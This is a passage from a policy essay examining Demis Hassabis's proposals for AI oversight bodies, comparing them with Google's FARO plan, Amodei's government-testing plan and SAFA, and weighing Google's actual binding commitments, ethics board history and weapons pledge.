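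Hassabis has partial answers to this. Smaller developers would be exempt until they built a frontier model, and the independent majority on the board could outvote the labs. He also told Axios that "frontier" status would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset", so companies might want to qualify. That prestige may appeal to a start-up looking for investors, but it would appeal less to a company whose product the board has just delayed, and not at all to a developer who mainly wants to release quickly.

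The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* asks whether a body funded by the labs could ever tell them to stop. FINRA's answer to this problem is federal supervision. Hassabis proposed that in his July essay, but SAFA lacks it, so the criticism applies much more strongly to SAFA. Stan reports that Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and that the former Meta executive Nick Clegg also criticised it.

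Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, agrees that outside testers can find faults but thinks they can't change a company's behaviour on their own. She told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that companies must be required to fix what the testers find and that someone must be clearly responsible for each step. Otherwise, the tests could become a "checkbox exercise". This is probably the most useful of the criticisms, because the labs could act on it without a new law, for example by signing contracts that oblige them to delay a model until an auditor confirms the repair.

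Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* takes a similar view of Hassabis's June appeal. It calls his offer "obviously self-serving", since companies prefer one set of rules everywhere, but recommends that governments accept it and use the standards to protect the public as well. Rules that a company wants for selfish reasons can still be good, provided that somebody else can enforce them.

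### What about open models and China?

Hassabis would treat open and closed models the same and give open-source developers seats on the board. The rules would still be stricter in practice for open models. If testers find a dangerous flaw in a closed model after its release, the company can repair it or switch the model off, but a developer who has published a model's weights cannot get the copies back. The last check before release therefore matters more for an open model, and a cautious board might fail one that it would have passed if its weights had stayed private.

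That difference in treatment would be justified if the danger were real, but it would also benefit Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which do not release the weights of their best models. A board would need to publish its reasons whenever it failed an open model that competed with theirs.

China is a harder case. A Chinese developer that wanted American customers would have a reason to take the tests, but one that sold only at home or gave its model away would not. In the newsletter where he reported support for a FINRA-style body, Kahn also noted that the Chinese company Moonshot had surprised the world with its Kimi K3 model and that President Xi had signalled continued support for open-source AI. American law could punish a company that used a banned Chinese model but could do little about individuals who had downloaded one.

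OpenAI has been more willing to include China from the start. In May its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested that China could join a worldwide body, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) compares to the IAEA. In September Musk proposed that the leading American labs and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" test each other's models. Rubio-Licht doubts that Chinese labs would cooperate easily.

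The best reply to this objection is that the United States could reduce some risks without China. Most of the leading labs are American, and a test that stopped one of them from releasing a dangerous model would be worth having even if Chinese labs ignored it. This reply is weaker for a slowdown, because the American labs would give up part of their lead.

### Amodei's alternative

Amodei wants the government itself to have the final say. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft, cars and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He would require tests for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse.

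The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of those four areas. A public agency like the FAA could run the tests, or the government could license private organisations to run them and inspect their work. Amodei's plan therefore allows for a body similar to the one Hassabis wants. The two plans differ mainly on who can stop a release and whether companies should have a voluntary period first.

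| Plan | Who tests | Government's role | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and the National Labs | Supervises the body | Yes, once passing becomes compulsory |
| Sacks's ratings body | An industry body | None described | None; ratings would be voluntary |
| SAFA | Outside testers, perhaps SAFA too | None | None announced |
| Amodei's plan | A public agency or licensed private testers | Decides on releases | Yes, from the start |

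Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would also put a federal regulator in charge. The regulator could take advice from industry but could never lower a standard below a level it had already set. ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and a court could quickly review any emergency order.

A public agency would be harder for the labs to control than SAFA, but easier for a president to misuse. The government had already frozen Anthropic's models without a settled procedure, and a new agency would give it a permanent power to freeze models. Amodei tries to limit this danger by confining the agency to the four risks and asking for safeguards against political favouritism. Those limits would have to be written into the law, because otherwise an administration that wanted to punish a company could call almost any capable model a cyber risk.

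Amodei would also need Congress to act, and he complains in the same essay that legislation can take years. That may be why Anthropic is helping to plan SAFA, even though SAFA would have none of the blocking power he asked for. An industry body could at least start developing tests that a future agency could take over.

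## Do the proposals commit Google to anything?

Hassabis's proposals for international bodies do not commit Google to anything. His proposal for an American standards body has progressed further, because Google has proposed a similar body as company policy and is helping to plan SAFA, but neither obliges the company to do anything yet. The rules that bind Google are mostly US state and European laws, which require it to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, but not to share research with rivals or join a pause.

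How far a statement commits Google depends on who made it and what happens if the company ignores it. A personal opinion from Hassabis does not bind anyone at Google. In a company position, Google says what it would like governments to do, and it can change that position. In a voluntary pledge, Google promises to do something itself and loses some reputation if it breaks the promise. A legal duty is stronger because a regulator or a court can punish the company for breaching it.

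| Proposal | Level reached by December 2026 | Google's part so far |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC for AI | Personal opinion | Commented on drafts of the International AI Safety Report |
| CERN for AI safety | Personal opinion | None announced |
| IAEA for AI | Personal opinion | None announced |
| CERN for AGI | Personal opinion | None announced |
| A pause, if everyone joins | Personal opinion | None announced |
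| FINRA-style standards body | Company position | Published its own version in June 2026 |
| SAFA | Joint plan with OpenAI and Anthropic | Helping to design it |

### Who was speaking in July 2026?

Hassabis published his July essay on his own Substack and signed it with his job titles at Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs. Google appears nowhere else in the text. He writes that the United States "could establish" the standards body and that frontier labs "would voluntarily share" their models with it, but does not promise that his own lab will. Axios called the essay a "personal manifesto", which seems right.

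Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, endorsed the essay, which gives it more weight inside the company than a remark at Davos. But his endorsement does not commit Google to handing over a model.

The company was vaguer in August, when The Wall Street Journal asked about Hassabis's talks with officials. According to the Chinese summary by 凤凰网科技, a Google spokesperson replied that the safety of advanced models was vital to society and that Hassabis was unusually well placed to advance it. The spokesperson added that Hassabis had chosen his new role to concentrate on scientific breakthroughs and the future of AGI. The quoted reply supports Hassabis and his goal but does not commit Google to the body he was trying to set up.

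### Google's own version

Google published a similar plan almost three weeks before the essay. In *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), the company asks federal policymakers to consider a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. The industry would pay for it, and an agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would supervise it. Its models include FINRA and the body that sets reliability rules for the North American electricity grid.

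Companies would become members once they had developed a frontier model. At first, a model could count as frontier if its training had used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the threshold in some existing rules. FARO or a government standards office would then replace that threshold with a test of what the model can do, such as help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

Each member would publish a safety framework setting out which abilities it considers dangerous and how it will respond to them. Once a year, a professional auditor would check whether the member had followed its own framework. The member would also formally confirm to FARO that it had followed the framework before releasing a materially new model. Once FARO had agreed technical standards, it could require audits against those instead.

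An audit of this kind can show only that a company followed its own framework, so a lab with a weak framework could pass every year. The auditors would work from a set list of documents, the company could fix problems before the report was final, and the report would go to FARO in confidence. There is good reason to keep some findings secret, because publishing security holes would help attackers, but Google could have proposed a public summary. Without one, outsiders would have to trust FARO's judgement.

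| | Google's FARO | Hassabis's standards body |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Annual audit of whether a lab follows its own framework | Voluntary testing of models before release |
| Who examines the model before release | The lab, which confirms that it followed its framework | The body, with federal agencies |
| Later step | Audits against common standards | A compulsory pass for the US market |
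| Coordinated slowdown | Not included | Possible |

Google has adopted only the milder part of Hassabis's plan as policy. The company wants FARO to work alongside government testing, not replace it, so officials would still see some models early. But its version leaves out a slowdown, the idea in his essay closest to what he discussed at Davos.

It is also unclear whether Google wants the audits to be compulsory. The policy paper describes FARO's precedents as bodies that write and enforce binding rules. But on the day Google published the paper, Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, wrote of "independent, voluntary audits" in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026).

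Even a compulsory FARO might not be very strict if it behaved like FINRA. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to obey the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label risky brokers "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG, a consultancy that has a reason to look for faults because it advises law firms in disputes with brokers, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label.

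Yoshua Bengio told reporters that he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear timetable for making it compulsory, which neither Google nor Hassabis has published.

### No CERN, IAEA or IPCC in Google's policy papers

Google does not mention CERN, the IAEA or the IPCC in its FARO paper. Internationally, it proposes that other governments sign agreements with the United States to automatically accept any model that FARO has verified. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, asked Google's Kent Walker whether anyone would trust a system so rooted in America, and whether an international scheme should come first. Walker answered that governments could "pursue parallel tracks" and welcomed planned talks between the United States and China (Frazier and Walker (2026), in *Google's Kent Walker on Regulating Frontier AI*). He hoped the leading labs would agree first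 and other countries would sign up afterwards.

Two of Walker's other answers fit poorly with the international models. He said regulators should look at "outputs, not inputs", but most plans for an IAEA for AI start by counting chips, an input. He also said the industry should aim "not to lock things up with a small group, but to have open innovation". He was answering a question about emergency kill switches, so he may not have had Hassabis in mind. But under a CERN for AGI, one group would take the last steps towards AGI, and it is hard to see how Google could support both that and open innovation.

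Google was further from Hassabis's international ideas in 2025. On 13 March, it sent the Trump administration its recommendations for a national AI plan, titled *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). The recommendations don't mention any of the three institutions either. Google complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" of AI. It asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models, lead on voluntary tests, and oppose foreign rules that held back American companies.

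Google also proposed an international norm of "home government" testing, in which a company would work with its own government to test a model for threats to national security, and other countries would accept the result. India or France, for example, would accept American officials' tests of Gemini. This would save companies from repeating the same tests in dozens of countries, but it is nearly the opposite of an international inspectorate like the IAEA, which exists because states were not willing to trust each other's assurances.

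In the same submission, Google argued that governments should generally avoid "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models". Hassabis's compulsory test would not necessarily conflict with that position, since it would come at release and not during development, but his coordinated slowdown would. A month after the submission, he told TIME that he wanted international standards for how developers build AI.

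By June 2026 Google had moved some way towards Hassabis's position. It was asking for a supervised regulator, not just voluntary tests. It still wanted the federal government to lead on national security, but it now pointed out that it had supported some state laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. The federal government had also issued an order on early access to models and imposed export controls on Anthropic, so Google may have been responding to events as much as to Hassabis. The FARO paper draws on Google DeepMind's work on governance, which suggests that he or his staff had some influence.

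The FARO paper separates frontier models from ordinary AI products such as chatbots, for which Google proposes mostly adapting existing law. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that the company is "helping define what counts as an AI problem". The distinction is reasonable, because a regulator that tests for biological weapons need not also decide how a chatbot talks to teenagers. But Google has a commercial interest in where the line falls. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their main products, and that Google is pushing for loopholes. Her report covers chatbots, not AGI, but it is a good reason to judge Google's support for regulation by the details of particular bills.

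### What does bind Google?

Google made its most demanding promise about frontier AI at the Seoul summit in May 2024, when it and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company decides what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and promises not to develop or release a model if it cannot keep the risk below that level.

This goes further than anything Hassabis said at Davos in that it does not depend on what rivals do. But Google sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it, and nobody can fine the company for a lenient judgment.

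Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework puts the promise into practice. It lists dangerous abilities, sets levels at which each would need stronger protection, and describes how staff test for them. In the February 2025 version, Google added that whether it adopted the protections might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since a safeguard at one lab does little good if the same ability is available elsewhere. Hassabis makes the same argument about a pause, but here it is in a company document and weakens a promise Google had already made.

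| Instrument | Status | Outside inspection | Shared research | Duty to pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Outside tests where appropriate | No | Yes, if the company finds the risk intolerable |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Company policy | At Google's discretion | No | Google decides |
| EU general-purpose AI code | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Usually outside evaluators; the Commission can also ask for access | No | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
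| California's SB 53 | Law | No; companies disclose any use of outside testers | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law | No | No | No |

The EU code comes closest to an inspectorate. In 2025 Google agreed to sign it but warned that Europe's rules could slow the spread of AI there. Signatories promise to continue with a model only if they judge its most serious risks acceptable, and they normally have to let independent evaluators test it. Under the AI Act, on which the code is based, the European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or take it off the European market if the danger is serious enough.

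California's law, SB 53, requires a large developer such as Google to publish its own safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state. Google can change its framework, but it must publish and explain the changes. In *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain that California trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. They note that New York and Illinois have since followed with similar frameworks, and that California still needs better testing capacity and a plan for AI that improves itself.

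SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 averages more than that every three minutes. The fine alone will not change what Google does, but a public finding that it broke its own safety rules might.

Google also did not sign the Paris Declaration, a voluntary pledge from November 2026, although three of its main rivals did. Google may have had an ordinary legal or diplomatic reason, but the pledge was quite mild, and signing it would have been an easy way to show support for international rules.

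### The ethics board and the fight for independence

An independent ethics board was reportedly a condition of Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. Andreas Kirsch, who works at Google DeepMind, says that the board met once, informally, in 2015 and that the company then effectively abandoned it. His account appears in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a July 2026 post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Google and DeepMind would not reveal who sat on the board, according to the encyclopedia article *Google DeepMind*.

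Hassabis and his co-founders then spent several years negotiating for DeepMind's independence from Google, at one point suggesting a legal structure like a non-profit's. They argued that a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, saying the idea made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind. Senior executives had earlier objected that AI was too important to the company to let go.

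Google's argument about money was fair, since DeepMind had no outside customers and depended on its owner for billions of dollars. A spokesperson has since said that DeepMind looks for the best structure for its goals and that this "naturally" changes over time. Hassabis seems to have come to agree. Kirsch quotes him as saying, "Safety isn't about governance structures," and reports that he wanted to put the effort that had gone into negotiating with Google into building trust instead.

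These events are good evidence that Hassabis meant what he later said about sharing control of AGI, because he spent years on the idea when it brought him no publicity. They are also the best reason to doubt that Google would agree. A CERN for AGI would require Google to give up much more than DeepMind's founders asked it to, and Google's AI is now worth far more than it was then.

The reorganisation of August 2026 went further in the same direction. Hassabis wrote that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", and a Google spokesperson described his new role as expanded. But his successor reports to Pichai and works in California, and three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that the move was part of a broader structural change (*How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026).

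### The weapons pledge

In 2018 Google promised not to use its AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. The same year, Hassabis and DeepMind signed a separate public pledge not to help anyone build or use autonomous weapons designed to kill. Google dropped its promise in February 2025, and Hassabis and James Manyika announced the new principles in a joint post. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on uses that include national security.

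In April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the American military use its technology. Mowshowitz says more than 600 employees had asked it not to, and describes the terms as allowing any lawful use, without special limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher, was one of them. He had organised a petition that more than 250 Google DeepMind employees signed, and he proposed a body to review military uses. When he wrote to Hassabis, Hassabis told him to send the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says they did nothing with it before Google signed.

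Hassabis says that "nothing's changed about our principles". He could mean that Google still weighs benefits against harms, and that selling a general-purpose model to an army is different from building an autonomous weapon. Turner replies that Hassabis co-wrote the post that removed the ban, so something clearly did change. Mowshowitz accepts that Pichai may have overruled Hassabis, but blames Hassabis for then acting as if nothing had happened.

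Turner has the stronger argument about Google's written principles. Google was entitled to change its policy, and it did so publicly. But it dropped the pledge partly because of international competition, which would also put pressure on a promise to pause AI development.

### A late safety report

Google's record on smaller promises is mixed too. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published a report on the model's safety only weeks later. Fortune reported in April that an AI governance expert found the report "meager". Google said the first release was experimental and that fuller documents would follow when the model was ready for general use.

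That is reasonable for a small trial, but less so when the public can already use the model. If the report had revealed a serious danger, people outside the company would have learned of it too late to act. SB 53 now requires a developer to publish its report no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model. The law exempts releases that are mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so Google could still make its old argument in some cases.

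### Cheap talk, or a problem nobody can solve alone?

Mowshowitz thinks Hassabis's plan would be an improvement and praises him for proposing it. But he calls it "the least you could do" and warns that calling on others to act can become "only cheap talk" if nothing follows. Hassabis asks governments to create institutions and rivals to cooperate. If they don't, Google carries on as before, and Hassabis still gains a reputation for caution.

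Others are harsher. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, told reporters that the July plan was "self-serving". Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, complained that Hassabis had proposed a way to find out whether models are dangerous but no plan for what to do if they are. His criticism is mostly fair, since the clause about a slowdown is so short.

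Google would also have gained from a slowdown that summer. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released much stronger models. This gave Google an obvious reason to ask for a slowdown, but it can't be the only one, because Hassabis was talking about careful, shared work on the last steps to AGI long before Google fell behind in 2026.

The kinder interpretation is that Hassabis is describing his position accurately. Someone in the prisoners' dilemma he described at Stanford would build AI as carefully as competition allows, ask publicly for rules that apply to everyone, and refuse to stop alone, which is roughly what he has done. Kahn reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the July plan and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk each called it thoughtful. Other labs may therefore feel caught in the same dilemma, though it is also easy for rivals to praise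 a plan that doesn't yet require anything of them.

An episode from around 2019 counts against the kinder interpretation. According to four people who knew about it, OpenAI proposed to Hassabis that if either lab came close to AGI, it would tell the other, and the two teams would then work together so that neither cut corners on safety. Hassabis preferred that DeepMind continue alone. Neither company answered reporters' questions about this.

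The offer was very close to a two-member version of the joint project he now calls his dream. He may have had good reasons to refuse, since he may not have trusted OpenAI and Google might not have let him agree. But he refused when there were few serious competitors, and collective problems are easier to solve with fewer players.

Hassabis may well be sincere, and his proposals may still tell us little about what Google will do. He wanted an ethics board and an independent DeepMind, and got neither in a lasting form. Since August 2026 he has not run the unit that builds Gemini. Walker's policy papers are probably a better guide to the company's future behaviour than Hassabis's interviews.

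### What evidence would settle it?

Google could turn the Davos answer into a written offer, naming the labs and countries that had to agree, specifying which work would stop and for how long, and promising to stop once they had all signed. If Hassabis's condition is sincere, Google would give up almost nothing by doing this, because the promise would have no effect until everyone else joined. A company relying on the others never to agree would want to keep the terms vague in case they did.

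A bill in Congress would be another test. Google has said it wants a federally supervised regulator, so it should be willing to support a bill that lets the regulator block a release and sets a date for the tests to become compulsory. If its lobbyists instead ask for voluntary audits, confidential reports and exemptions for its main products, that would be strong evidence for the cynical view.

Google could take some steps without anyone else's agreement. It could give outside testers 30 days with every new frontier model and publish their findings, including unfavourable ones. It has already shown that it can tolerate a delay. It announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and had still not released it in late July, reportedly because the model was not good enough at some coding tests. Holding back a finished model for as long because of a safety test, while a rival released one, would be better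 evidence of Google's commitment than another essay.
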